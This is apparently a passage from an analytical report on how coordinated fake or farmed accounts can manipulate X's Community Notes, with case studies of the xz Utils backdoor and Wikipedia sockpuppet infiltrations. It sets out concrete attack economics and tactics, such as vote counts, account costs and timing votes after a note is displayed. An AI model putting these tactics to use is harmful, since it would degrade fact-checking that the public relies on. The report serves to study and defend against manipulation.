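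The attacker doesn't need to place accounts precisely. When Selvam and colleagues moved each added rater to a random position within 0.15 of the ideal one, 99% of cases needed at most one extra rating. They also found that the same method, used in reverse, could pull many displayed notes below 0.40 with a handful of ratings.

### How a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score

Selvam and colleagues also found that voting against a note can sometimes raise its intercept. If everything except the note's own numbers stays fixed, the effect of one added rating has this form:

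change in note intercept = [(α − β × rater factor) × rating + other terms] / positive number

Here β is the sum of the existing raters' factors, and α is the sum of their squares plus a penalty. The other terms do not depend on whether the new rater chooses "helpful" (1) or "not helpful" (0). A "helpful" rating gives the higher intercept when the expression in parentheses is positive, and a "not helpful" rating does when it is negative.

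For the note with a hundred supporters at +0.4, β is 40 and α is about 17.8. The expression is then 33.8 for a new rater at −0.4 but only 1.8 for another supporter at +0.4, so more supporters like that barely matter. For a new rater at +1 it is −22.2, so a "not helpful" rating from them helps the note more than a "helpful" one.

In the line-fitting picture, the note intercept is the height of the note's line at the centre. The line rises from 0.35 there, through the cluster of supporters at +0.4, to about 1.05 at +1. A "not helpful" rating at +1 pulls that end of the line down. The hundred ratings at +0.4 act like the pivot of a seesaw, so the line rises at the centre. That one vote against the note raises the intercept from 0.35 to about 0.43, while a "helpful" vote from the same account would have raised it to only 0.37.

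This note would still be hidden, because it has no approvals from the other side. The effect also needs unusual conditions. The existing raters must sit close together on one side of zero, and the new rater must be further out on that side. Selvam and colleagues say exploiting the effect is rarely an attacker's best move.

The score has a weakness when all of a note's raters are on one side. The note's intercept is then extrapolated to a viewpoint from which nobody has voted, and a single rating from a distant viewpoint can change it sharply. This could also mislead an investigator who looks only for accounts that approved the same note, because one of the accounts promoting it might have voted against it.

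### The $30.50 estimate

Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost of manipulating one note with a simple formula:

cost = model training + (votes × accounts per vote × cost per account) + (votes × cost per vote)

This estimate assumes that the attack takes ten votes. Training the prediction model costs almost nothing, because processing the text of every note costs less than $20 at commercial prices and fits within one provider's free allowance. Each vote needs one account, since any contributor can rate any note. An account costs $3 for a month on a prepaid phone plan, and a vote costs about five cents in labor, based on ten seconds of work at California's minimum wage. The total is $30.50, with $0 for training, $30 for accounts and $0.50 for labor.

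This covers only one month of the phone plans. Eligibility requires six months, which brings the cost of ten plans to $180. If the attacker keeps the plans throughout, $180 is a minimum, because the accounts can start building their rating histories only after X admits them.

The estimate also omits the cost of giving the accounts opposed viewpoints. In the simulation, this took 100 ratings per account, so ten accounts would need 1,000 ratings, or $50 at five cents each. The first manipulated note would therefore cost about $230, more than seven times the published figure.

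But the attacker can use the same accounts again. If the $230 of preparation is spread over eight notes, the average cost, including the votes, falls to about $29 per note, and over twenty notes it falls to $12. Each additional month of phone plans adds $30, and X may catch the accounts in the meantime. The $30.50 estimate is therefore too low for a single attack and could be too high for a long campaign.

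Selvam and colleagues intended the formula mainly to show which part of an attack costs most, and they conclude that it is the accounts. That still holds if phone plans cost $180 and ratings cost $50. It is less certain if each account needs about 325 ratings to build its reputation, because the labour for ten accounts then costs about $160. X has no public tool for submitting ratings, so the work is harder to automate.

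The formula does not include detection. It treats accounts as disposable, so an attacker who loses one loses only what they have already put into it. That is reasonable for an attack on one note, but a patient attacker who has prepared accounts for a year has more to lose. Selvam and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding detection over a long campaign may also take more accounts than the formula assumes.

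### How far the results apply to the live system

The study shows that the core algorithm has this weakness, but not that anyone could carry out the whole attack on X today. Selvam and colleagues worked on a copy of the public data and did not manipulate any live notes. They also tested the two parts of the attack separately. They used simulated accounts to show that an attacker could spread accounts across the viewpoint range, and calculated the resistance scores by adding hypothetical ratings to individual notes. They did not run X's complete scoring system on a target note after a set of prepared accounts had voted on it.

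X has several safeguards outside the core algorithm. It looks for groups of accounts with suspiciously similar ratings, and since this research it has also compared a note's overall score with a score based only on ratings it requested from contributors. Contributors can attach complaints to a "not helpful" rating, for example that a note has no sources. If a note receives many such complaints, X raises the required intercept from 0.40 to 0.50. Some of the notes the study counts as vulnerable would therefore need more ratings in practice. The rule requiring four approvals from each side offers less protection, because controlled accounts with opposed viewpoints can supply them.

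The calculation also assumes that nobody else reacts. On the live platform, an attacker who wants a bad note to stay up may need extra accounts to counter ratings from other users once the note is displayed.

Other simplifications make the attack look harder than it might be. Adding the best rating one at a time can miss a smaller combination that would also work. The simulation gave every account average generosity, but approval from an account that usually rates harshly would raise a note's score more. A model given the original post and the linked sources might also predict a note's position more accurately. Selvam and colleagues do not estimate the combined effect of the simplifications, so the true number of ratings needed could be higher or lower than their figures.

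Some of the authors work at X and have an interest in presenting its safeguards favourably. They still published a serious weakness in their own system, and outsiders can check most of the central results because X's data and code are public. Independent evidence on how well all the safeguards together stop this attack would be more useful than another test of the core algorithm.

Bridging still makes an attacker work harder than Birdwatch's old 84% rule did, because fake accounts now also need rating histories that put them on different sides. This takes preparation but little money, about $50 for ten accounts.

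### Would a better model of viewpoints help?

An obvious response is to infer raters' viewpoints more accurately. In Indicator's *Inside a pro conservative influence operation on Community Notes*, Alexander Stewart, an informatics researcher at Indiana University Bloomington, calls X's algorithm "bad at inferring people's bias". One number can't capture every disagreement, so two people with the same rater factor may differ on many subjects.

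X could give each contributor several viewpoint numbers instead of one. An attacker would then have to make the accounts differ in more ways, and a history that looked convincing on the main political axis might look odd on another. But *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X still uses a single number "to avoid overfitting", which here means treating random quirks in the ratings as real differences of viewpoint. X expects to add more numbers as its data grow.

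Selvam and colleagues warn that the extra numbers might capture differences in writing style or humour, so that the algorithm would reward agreement between groups that are not really opposed. Goyal and colleagues add that a typical contributor has rated fewer than 1% of notes, which leaves little data for estimating several numbers per person. More numbers could make a false history harder to construct, but the algorithm would still infer them all from ratings that the account's owner chose, so they can't show whether the history is sincere.

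Another option is to give some raters more influence than others. Once X's model has accounted for a rater's viewpoint and generosity, it gives every rating equal influence on the note's score. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings are predictable. Goyal and colleagues calculated such weights from Community Notes data and found that they rose sharply for raters with more extreme viewpoints. This weighting could therefore give extra influence to accounts that an attacker had placed far apart in viewpoint.

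Goyal and colleagues instead estimate how closely each person's ratings follow note quality after removing the effects of viewpoint and generosity. They tested this on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. In simulated coordinated attacks, the scores of targeted notes moved substantially less under this method than under the current model.

The method mainly penalizes accounts that keep rating badly. It estimates each account's weight from its whole history, so someone who had rated carefully for months could start an attack with a high weight, and one dishonest vote would barely reduce that weight. Goyal and colleagues say the method protects against naive attacks and do not claim that it would stop every strategic rater.

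## How a small group can suppress notes and defeat the reputation filter

Keeping a note hidden takes less preparation than faking agreement, which requires accounts with opposed rating histories. Every note starts out hidden and stays hidden until both sides approve it, so a few accounts with ordinary partisan records, all on the same side, can be enough to block it.

### Why hiding a note takes fewer votes

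The scoring arithmetic favours whoever votes against a note. When a note's raters are balanced, so that their viewpoints cancel out, Laprevotte's analysis of the display threshold comes down to this condition:

sum of adjusted ratings ≥ 0.40 × (number of ratings + 9)

With the same adjustment for generosity as before, a "helpful" rating counts as 0.66 and a "not helpful" rating as −0.34. Every new rating of either kind also adds 0.40 to the right-hand side, so a "helpful" rating brings a note only 0.26 closer to display, while a "not helpful" rating pushes it 0.74 further away, enough to cancel nearly three "helpful" ratings.

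Many displayed notes score only slightly above the level at which they would lose their status. In Laprevotte's reconstruction of the core scorer, the median note that X published scores 0.416, and the median number of ratings on a published note is 57. For a note with both values, two "not helpful" ratings from politically neutral accounts lower the score to about 0.394, and a third lowers it to 0.383. The third rating can matter because, as Selvam and colleagues explain, X sometimes lets a displayed note keep its status until its score falls below 0.39.

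Laprevotte also simulated attacks on 10,000 displayed notes and 10,000 pending ones, adding one rating from each controlled account. The table shows the share of notes whose status changed when the accounts were already established.

| Controlled accounts | Displayed notes hidden | Pending notes promoted |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 24.4% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 39.9% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 66.4% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 82.9% | 18.3% |
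| 20 | 92.6% | 66.5% |

The gap is widest for small groups and mostly closes by twenty accounts. These figures come from a reconstruction of the core algorithm that agrees only moderately with X's real decisions, and they leave out X's other safeguards and any reaction from honest raters. The percentages could be far off for the live system, but the difference between the two columns is too large for these limitations to explain easily.

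Some of this asymmetry is a design choice, because requiring strong evidence for publication makes notes hard to promote and easy to suppress. When Laprevotte tested an additional publication rule that accepts notes more readily, the share of displayed notes that one established account could hide fell from 24.4% to 5.6%. But the share of pending notes that five accounts could promote rose from 4.0% to 17.7%.

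Delaying a note can be enough to suppress it, even if the suppressor doesn't win the vote. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undisplayed notes that met all the main conditions except the score. About a third had ratings good enough to pass eventually, but too few of them. Among the older notes in that third, 44.3% received no further ratings from qualified contributors after the first day. An attacker who holds a note below the threshold for a day therefore has a fair chance that qualified contributors will have stopped rating it.

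### Ordinary disagreement can block a note too

A false rumour about the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026 shows how far one side's refusal can go without an organised attack. Posts on X claimed that a conservative candidate, Spencer Pratt, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. The claim came from a screenshot taken between two updates of the Associated Press's automated feed, which had updated one group of candidates sixty seconds before Pratt's. Pratt gained 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than either main rival.

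In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) found 60 notes on 29 posts that repeated the claim and together had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes corrected the rumour, and X displayed none of them. A public tracking tool classed nearly all of these 51 as having "no consensus", so the cause was not a lack of ratings. DiResta attributes the deadlock to partisan distrust and presents no evidence of a coordinated campaign.

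Such deadlocks help an attacker hide, because a failed note on a divisive subject looks the same whether thousands of sincere people rejected it or a handful of controlled accounts cast the few deciding votes.

### What share of bad raters breaks the system

Nobody knows which notes on X deserve display, so researchers can't directly count how many good ones a group of bad raters has suppressed. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong and colleagues avoid this problem by simulating the whole crowd. Each simulated note has a true helpfulness and political lean, and each simulated rater has a true generosity and viewpoint. They generated ratings from those values, ran X's published algorithm on the ratings and compared the results with the true values.

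The main simulations had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings. The number of ratings per note and per rater, and the mix of "helpful" and "not helpful" votes, followed the patterns in X's data. Even with no bad raters, no polarisation and no preference for one side's notes, the algorithm failed to publish 30 to 40% of the notes that should have been displayed.

The bad raters voted honestly on notes that did not deserve display. When a note did deserve it, they reversed their vote, so they were as likely to rate it "not helpful" as an honest rater was to rate it "helpful". They therefore looked like everyone else most of the time. They also knew each note's true quality, which a real attacker would have to judge or predict.

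In the first set of attacks, the bad raters acted independently and opposed every good note they came across. When they made up about 12% of the pool, the algorithm published none of the good notes, only unhelpful ones. When they reversed their votes only about 70% of the time, it took more than 20% of the pool to produce the same result.

In the second set, the bad raters attacked only good notes with a particular political lean. Suppression of those notes began to rise when bad raters made up about 5% of the pool and became total at about 20%. The algorithm published around 20% of all notes on the targeted side before the attack and about 1% afterwards. Notes on the other side were almost unaffected. This would suit a political campaign better than a general breakdown, because corrections would keep appearing on its opponents' posts.

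The number of attackers needed depends on how honest raters behave. Truong and colleagues calculated that the share of coordinated bad raters needed to suppress 90% of the targeted notes ranged from 5% to 19%. The attack was easier when honest raters were polarised or chose notes by side, whether they favoured their own side's notes or their opponents'. The simulations used extreme settings. In the polarised runs, the two camps' average viewpoints were −1 and +1, roughly the limits of what X infers for real contributors. Raters who chose by side did so every time. X's contributors also favour some notes over others, but less completely, so the share needed for a crowd like X's is probably between 5% and 19%.

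### How the reputation filter stops working

X's reputation filter is supposed to prevent small groups from suppressing notes by dropping raters whose ratings match fewer than about two-thirds of final verdicts. In the simulation, it removed almost all the bad raters while they were scarce, but stopped removing them at about the point where the system broke down. The filter measures accuracy only against the final verdicts, so bad raters' records improve once they can shift those verdicts.

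Suppose an honest contributor has matched 15 of 20 verdicts, for a score of 0.75, and an attacker has matched 12 of 20, for 0.60. The attackers then turn three good notes from "helpful" to "not helpful". The honest contributor had supported all three, and the attacker had opposed them. The attacker now passes the filter at 0.75, and the honest contributor fails at 0.60.

A small group could rarely bring about such a reversal on X. By the arithmetic above, it would take about 106 "not helpful" ratings from neutral accounts to lower the typical displayed note from 0.416 to −0.05, where X labels notes "not helpful". Removing the note from display would take only two or three. A note that reaches no verdict doesn't count in anyone's record, so a small group can usually avoid the penalty for bad ratings, though it earns no credit for them.

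The filter also removes honest raters. When the bad raters were coordinated, most of the raters it removed were honest, even at levels where it still caught many of the bad ones. Each honest rater it removes increases the weight of the attackers it misses. If it missed 100 attackers in a pool of 1,000 and removed 200 honest raters, the attackers' share would rise from 10% to 12.5%. When Truong and colleagues reran the coordinated attacks with the filter off, the error rates barely changed.

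Farmed accounts would be even harder for the filter to catch, because an attacker who rarely misuses each one could keep its reputation well above the cut-off. But the runs with a 70% rate of bad behaviour suggest that rare misbehaviour is also too weak to break the whole system. Reputation farming therefore suits an attacker with a few chosen targets better than one who wants to stop all good notes.

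### What 12% means among a million raters

A small team could not break Community Notes as a whole in the way the simulation describes. The public data behind the simulation contained 1,153,498 raters. Twelve per cent of them is about 138,000 accounts, which would cost more than $400,000 a month at Selvam and colleagues' price for a phone plan. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025, with figures updated to June 2026) reports that 605,000 people rated at least one note in a month, and 12% of that smaller group is still about 73,000 people.

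Only part of the pool rates any given note. The simulation spread raters, even the coordinated ones, across the notes at random, so attackers who made up 20% of the pool supplied roughly 20% of the ratings on each targeted note. Real attackers can all rate the same note, so their share of its ratings matters more than their share of the pool.

If a note has 57 honest ratings, three controlled accounts make up 5% of the total, eight make up 12%, and fifteen make up 20%. These conversions are rough, because bad raters in the simulation also distorted the scores of other notes and other people. They are consistent with Laprevotte's separate test, in which ten accounts hid 83% of displayed notes.

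The simulation includes the core scoring model, the reputation filter and the basic display conditions, but omits other checks that X runs. One of these detects correlated raters and can drop suspicious ratings or recalculate scores without them. It is the omitted safeguard most likely to stop a group that keeps suppressing notes together. The study also could not test X's delay before display, because the simulated ratings had no timestamps.

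Several other safeguards protect only against false promotion. X recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters and holds back notes that then score too low. This check and the comparison with requested ratings can keep a bad note from being displayed, but they can't restore a good note that attackers have voted down. The rule that raises the display threshold to 0.50 after many complaints could help attackers suppress notes. Selvam and colleagues point out that attackers might need fewer votes if they attach the right complaints to their "not helpful" ratings.

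### Five accounts in the 2024 UK election

Indicator, a publication about online deception, found what it calls possibly the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes. During the 2024 UK general election campaign, five accounts worked to remove notes from 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other accounts tied to the Conservative Party. They rated 97% of the corrective notes on those posts "not helpful".

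The accounts also wrote notes arguing that the posts needed no correction. Contributors call these "no note needed" notes, and only other contributors see them. Indicator had earlier reported a finding by the fact-checking company Logically Facts that such arguments were delaying or blocking fact checks. In its example, a misleading post about the Indian politician Rahul Gandhi still had no visible note after nine days.

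The evidence that the five accounts were coordinated is fairly strong. They concentrated on the same posts and sometimes used identical wording, and two of them were active almost exclusively during the election. Five strangers would be unlikely to do all that by chance. The 97% figure alone would be weak evidence, because a loyal Conservative might sincerely reject nearly every note on the party's posts.

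This doesn't show whether one person ran all five accounts or several supporters agreed on a plan. Indicator could not establish who was behind them, and the Conservative Party, the Labour Party and X did not answer its questions before publication. The two accounts that became active for the election don't fit well with slow reputation farming. The other three could equally have been sleeper accounts or the accounts of regular contributors with strong opinions.

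Indicator reports that notes on the targeted posts lost their "helpful" status unusually often, and says the campaign "appears" to have caused this. Five accounts could plausibly have that effect, given how many notes the same number hid in Laprevotte's test. But other voters may also have objected to the notes, and Indicator says the group's arguments were not always wrong. The group also failed to remove some of the notes it opposed. Because X publishes its code and data, researchers can identify the notes the group did remove by recalculating each note's score without the five accounts' ratings and checking which notes would have stayed up.

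### How often notes disappear anyway

Any claim that attackers removed a note has to allow for ordinary losses. The baseline is the 30.2% of displayed notes that later disappeared in Chuai and colleagues' data. The odds of disappearance were about 18% higher for notes on political posts and 22% higher for notes on posts by verified accounts, and a prime minister's posts in an election campaign fall into both categories. However, the odds were about 16% lower when the post's author leaned right, so not all of these patterns support an innocent explanation of the UK removals.

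Chuai and colleagues studied why notes disappear by comparing ratings in the four hours before and after a note went on display. They grouped raters by how similar their past ratings were to the note writer's. Display raised the number of ratings by 39% overall, but by 90% for notes that later disappeared and only 17% for those that survived. The extra ratings were mostly positive, but raters who usually disagreed with the writer became more negative, especially about notes that later disappeared.

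Those opponents supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in that period. When Chuai and colleagues reran X's algorithm without these ratings, the scores of the notes that had disappeared rose more than those of the notes that had survived. So a small minority of hostile ratings can have a large effect on real notes, as it did on simulated ones.

The hostile ratings may have been justified. Removing a note's critics will usually raise its score, whether or not their objections are valid. Chuai and colleagues argue that biased voting is a better explanation than poor notes, partly because most ratings remained positive. But a bridging algorithm is designed to discount a majority that comes mainly from one side, so objections from the other side may show that X displayed a note too early. Their stronger evidence is that the note writers' opponents also turned against notes that cited high-quality websites,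 which is harder to explain by poor note quality.

Chuai and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation. An attacker can exploit this by giving accounts a history of disagreeing with the people likely to write unwelcome notes, and voting only after those notes are displayed. The accounts would then behave just like the sincere opponents in the study. Waiting also lets the attacker see which notes are worth opposing, and ratings cast after a note is displayed normally don't affect an account's reputation score.

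### When honest contributors leave

An attacker's share of the ratings on a note is:

controlled ratings / (controlled ratings + honest ratings)

This share can grow even if the attacker adds no accounts. If a note has 60 honest ratings and five from controlled accounts, the attacker supplies 7.7% of the total. If half of the honest raters leave, that rises to 14.3%. Ordinary turnover favours the attacker, who has a reason to keep the accounts active, while honest volunteers may stop when they get bored or discouraged.

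When raters leave, good notes also slow down, because the fixed penalty, equivalent to nine ratings of zero, lowers a note's score more when it has few ratings. If everyone rates a note "helpful" and the raters are evenly balanced, its score is about 0.57 with 60 ratings and 0.51 with 30. A single vote against also lowers the score more at 30 ratings than at 60.

The best evidence of turnover comes from note writers. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that 40% of people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023 were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. The top 1% of writers have also written 36% of all helpful notes since 2024, so losing a few hundred people could noticeably reduce the supply of good notes.

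But fewer writers do not necessarily mean fewer raters, and an attacker's share depends on the number of raters. The number of people who have ever written or rated a note grew from 930,000 in December 2024 to 1,408,000 in June 2026, but that total includes people who left long ago, so it can't show whether the active crowd is growing. Monthly counts of ratings from established accounts on each subject would be more informative, because the overall total can be high even when too few honest raters cover one country's politics.

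Suppression might drive honest authors away if they give up when X doesn't display their notes. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tested this by comparing first-time authors whose notes scored just above and just below the display threshold. Having a first note published raised the estimated chance of writing another by 9.6 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −3.3 to 23.5, so the true effect could be zero. In May 2025, when nobody outside the programme could see notes on X for a short time, the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level.

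## Infiltrations and state-linked campaigns that lasted months or years

In open-source software and on Wikipedia, people have spent years earning trusted roles under false identities. These cases are better evidence of what an attacker does with a year or two to prepare than the five accounts that opposed notes during the 2024 UK election, whose record is too short. Both communities rely on volunteers who judge one another largely by past work, though neither uses a bridging algorithm. Both also keep public, dated logs, so outsiders can work out how long the preparation took and what exposed the attacker.

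### Two years of useful work on xz Utils

xz Utils is a free file-compression tool that many Linux systems include. Its maintainer, the person who decides what goes into the code, was Lasse Collin, who described it as "an unpaid hobby project". On 29 October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless patch (a proposed change to the code), and more followed. Cox (2024), in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, found nothing wrong with these early patches even in hindsight.

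Collin accepted Jia Tan's first contribution in February 2022. Two months later, "Jigar Kumar" began complaining on the project's mailing list that Jia Tan's work was waiting too long, although Collin had already accepted four of the patches. "Dennis Ens" joined the complaints in May. When Collin explained that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, Ens replied that "the community desires more" and suggested handing over part of the project. Cox thinks someone probably invented both characters to pressure Collin. One reason is that many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else online, even in leaked data. If so, this was synthetic consensus on a small scale, and two extra voices were enough because the attacker had only one person to persuade.

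By the end of June Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already", and by 30 December, 14 months after the first patch, Jia Tan could change the code directly. In the almost 14 months between then and the attack, Jia Tan began publishing new versions, redirected the reports from an automated bug-finding service and gained control of the project's web page. Some of the technical groundwork could have looked innocent to anyone who examined each step separately.

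On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added a backdoor, a concealed way into other people's computers, to xz inside files that looked like ordinary test data. The program that handles remote logins on several popular Linux systems also loads xz's code, so the backdoor would have let its owner run commands on those machines without logging in. The altered version came out the next day. Over the following month Jia Tan and "Hans Jansen", a name that, like Jia Tan, had no other trace online, urged the makers of Linux systems to adopt it.

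Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, reported the backdoor privately on 28 March and publicly a day later. According to TechRepublic's *XZ Utils Supply Chain Attack*, he had become curious about logins that used a lot of processor time and about errors from a testing tool. He said finding it "really required a lot of coincidences". Nobody found it by examining Jia Tan's record. The attacker had prepared for nearly 28 months and had use of the backdoor for 34 days, by which time it had mainly reached test versions of Linux.

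The last weeks of the xz campaign also show another risk of waiting: the target can change. On 29 February a developer proposed an unrelated cleanup of Linux software that would have cut the link between xz and the login program. Developers had mentioned the idea in January, and the security researcher Kevin Beaumont has speculated that the attacker knew about it and hurried. Anyone holding farmed accounts on X runs a similar risk whenever X changes its scoring code.

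The project's own logs tie the backdoor firmly to the Jia Tan account. The link to Kumar, Ens and Jansen is circumstantial but strong, since all three appeared when Jia Tan needed support. Cox does not identify the person or organisation behind the names. Boehs (2024), in *Everything I know about the XZ backdoor*, traced Jia Tan's chat connection to a machine that was probably a proxy, which relays traffic and hides the user's location. The patience and skill involved make state involvement plausible, but a small private group could also have managed two years of part-time programming.

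### Two Wikipedia administrators' elections

Wikipedia's administrators are volunteers who can delete pages and block other users, and other editors elect them in an open vote. In October 2021 an editor called Eostrix stood for the role after two years and 22,000 edits. In the archived vote, *Requests for adminship/Eostrix* (2021), a nominator recounts that Eostrix asked for support early that year, was advised to gain more experience, and returned after doing so. Eostrix mostly edited pages on owls and little-noticed places, and told voters that heated disputes were uncommon there. Several voters said they were relying on the two nominators' recommendation, so winning the support of two respected editors brought in more votes.

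After less than three days, Eostrix's bid for adminship stood at 123 to 1 in favor. Then the Arbitration Committee, the panel that settles Wikipedia's most serious disputes, blocked Eostrix as a second account of Icewhiz, a banned user. *The sockpuppet who ran for adminship and almost succeeded* (Artoria2e5, Bri and colleagues, 2021) quotes an editor who credited one committee member with pursuing the case "for quite some time". Some editors proposed checking every candidate's technical data, such as IP addresses, for signs of another account. Others objected on privacy grounds and argued that the data would not have exposed Eostrix anyway.

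Eostrix was probably Icewhiz, but outsiders can't confirm it. The committee was not unanimous and released little or no evidence. Someone claiming to be Eostrix denied it, and Icewhiz would neither confirm nor deny it. Members of an outside forum noticed that both accounts wrote "all be it" for "albeit". Sharing such a rare mistake is decent evidence, but it is weaker if they found it by searching thousands of edits for any match.

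Eostrix was blocked before becoming an administrator, so nobody knows what the account would have done with those powers. In the comments below the article, readers argued over who had lost more. One allowed two minutes for each of the 22,000 edits and estimated that Wikipedia had received more than 700 hours of free work. Another replied that only about 8,500 of the edits were to articles and that 84% of those were automated, which left roughly 48 hours of ordinary editing. This reader thought other volunteers had wasted far more time identifying and discussing the account. Any argument that a farmer's honest ratings make up for the harm should also count this time, because investigating farmed accounts takes effort even when the attack never happens.

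A second impostor did become an administrator, twice, under different accounts. *Admin bewilderingly unmasks self as sockpuppet of other admin* (Bri and JPxG, 2023) traces the person to an account named Wifione, which gained the role in 2010. The committee banned Wifione in 2015 after finding that the account had been used for search engine optimization connected with an Indian educational firm. Late that year the same person opened another account, later renamed Lourdes, and used it to run for administrator again, losing an election in early 2017 and winning one in 2018 by 207 votes to 3.

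Lourdes remained an administrator for about five years and took 2,282 administrative actions, though the account did little ordinary editing from 2020 to 2022. In November 2023 another editor accused Lourdes of pressuring people about their votes in someone else's election. In one message Lourdes reminded a voter of complaints Lourdes had acted on for them, then asked them to reconsider. About a day after the case opened, Lourdes replied "I am User:Wifione" and blocked their own account.

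This confession is the only public evidence, and the person who made it also admitted misleading a colleague about their real-life identity. Still, an honest administrator would have had little reason to invent it. The purpose of the deception remains unclear, and Bri and JPxG could not explain why someone would do years of productive work and then give up the account over a minor argument.

The size of these majorities gave little protection. If two hundred voters read the same misleading edit history, their checks are not independent, and most of them will make the same mistake.

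### Five hundred edits and a month's wait

Wikipedia grants some privileges without a vote. To edit articles on the Arab–Israeli conflict, an account must be at least 30 days old and have made at least 500 edits, which gives it a status called "extended confirmed". Because the requirement is only a number of edits, correcting 500 commas would meet it unless someone noticed and objected, and would take about 17 hours at two minutes each.

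In December 2024, Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee banned an editor partly for "encouraging other users to game the extended confirmed restriction". Jewish Journal's *Gaming the Wiki System* reports that this editor had been the resident Wikipedia expert of a pro-Palestinian chat channel. The committee also removed another editor's extended confirmed status, according to Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia's Supreme Court Bans Two Editors for Offsite Misconduct*. The evidence was private, so the public record doesn't show how many accounts got past the restriction by gaming it or what they then changed.

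The committee ran a public case on the same topic as well as the private one, and *Palestine-Israel articles 5* (Bri, 2024) describes what editors submitted to it. One analysis of twelve discussions about the article on Zionism found debates lasting months, recurring participants and "major problems with sockpuppetry", Wikipedia's term for using extra accounts deceptively. Another found editors calling for repeated votes on the same questions to wear down the opposition. These were participants' allegations, not findings by the committee. Wearing down opponents with repeated votes needs no false identity, because in a system that never closes, people who can keep turning up gain influence as others get tired.

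*Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed* (Bri, 2025) summarizes a remedy from the committee's early 2025 decision. Editors under this sanction may make no more than a third of their article and discussion edits on the conflict in any 30-day period. They must keep making at least two edits elsewhere for each one on the conflict, whereas they only have to meet the 500-edit rule once. The remedy also gives a determined editor a new reason to make trivial edits.

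It was hard to tell recruits from sincere allies here too. An editor complained that four others were "meatpuppets", which roughly means like-minded people recruited to support one side of a dispute. Wikipedia closed the complaint without action.

Attackers in a hurry are much easier to catch. *Sockpuppets rewrote Wikipedia to present Democratic candidates as socialists* (Mantzarlis, 2026) describes nine accounts that made 163 edits to pages tied to competitive races in the ten weeks before the US midterm elections. On 21 September, one account removed a description of Arizona candidate Amish Shah as a "moderate Democrat" and added links to socialist groups and policies. The changes stayed up in some form until 8 October, and the page received about 10,800 visits in that time, including any repeat visits.

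Wikipedia's administrators have since blocked 13 accounts in the case. Some shared devices and locations, and others restored deleted text within minutes or hours of a block on an earlier account. This is good evidence that the same person or group controlled them, but it doesn't show who. Although the edits matched how the Republican Party was describing Shah, any sympathiser could have copied the party's message. A patient group would have used separate devices and waited a week to restore the text from an unrelated account, or left it deleted.

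### Capture on Chinese Wikipedia

The earlier cases involved false identities or recruits, but on Chinese-language Wikipedia, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the encyclopaedia, was more worried about real volunteers. In September 2021, after investigating for nearly a year, it banned seven users and removed administrator or other special powers from 12 more. The action focused on Wikimedians of Mainland China, a group the Foundation did not recognise, which claimed about 300 members. The Signpost's *News and notes* (2021) reports that the Foundation feared "community capture", in which a group gains enough administrators to control a community's decisions. It suspected the group of organising votes outside Wikipedia to get administrators elected.

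Three hundred people are about 7.5% of the roughly 4,000 Chinese Wikipedia volunteers whom the Foundation addressed after the bans. Because only some volunteers vote in administrator elections, an organised group of that size can cast a much larger share of the votes. The Foundation also warned 12 users about canvassing, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (2021).

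Maggie Dennis, a vice-president of the Foundation, described two routes to harm. Some people had deliberately won their community's trust to gain access. Others had earned trust honestly and then became "vulnerable to exploitation and harm by external groups". The second route is difficult for any system that relies on track records, because an outsider who can threaten an established volunteer can exploit that person's honest record without building or buying one, and nothing in the record would look wrong.

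The threats seem to have been serious. Dennis said some users had been physically harmed, but gave no details. BBC News' *Wikipedia blames pro-China infiltration for bans* reports that "credible threats" that summer made the Foundation act faster. Members of an online chat group had discussed reporting Hong Kong editors to the city's national security police. One account in that discussion used the name of a Wikipedia user whom the Foundation later banned, but that user denied involvement.

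The evidence does not establish that this was a state operation. Dennis told the BBC that the infiltrators had tried to promote "the aims of China", but also that she had no information that would lead her to accuse the Chinese state. Wikimedians of Mainland China rejected the allegations as unsupported and complained that the Foundation had given its members no chance to reply. The Foundation investigated for a year but kept its evidence private, so outsiders cannot check the group's denial. The Foundation had good reasons for secrecy because volunteers were at physical risk, but the secrecy also means that other platforms can learn little from the case about how to recognise capture.

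### Posting is a different job from rating

The largest recent disclosure about X concerns posts. In August 2026 the company announced that it had identified a bot farm of about 200,000 "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts" (Nitzberg, 2026, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*). About 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy, claiming, for example, that data centres were raising household electricity bills and straining the grid. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that real data support many of these concerns, and X itself called the debate legitimate.

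X did not say who ran the accounts, what tied them to China, how many people saw the posts or what the other 199,800 accounts were doing. The number of accounts is weak evidence of a large budget, because phone verification for all of them would have cost about $20,000 at the Cambridge index's average price of $0.10.

In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) explains why a platform's own claim is not enough to establish who is behind a network. Login patterns, device information and IP addresses may give a company confidence that a network operates from China, but they don't always establish who runs it or whether the government directs it. DiResta has a stake in arguing that outsiders should see the data, because she worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which used to analyse such networks for the public. Still, past data releases support her argument.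 Twitter used to release datasets on networks it had removed, and outside researchers sometimes found that the evidence did not fit the company's description.

They also found that large networks often reached hardly anyone. In October 2022 Twitter gave researchers data on six networks aimed at the US midterms, three of which it had linked to China and three to Iran. Of the networks' 705,864 tweets, 84% received no likes. DiResta's rule is not to treat evidence of effort as evidence of impact.

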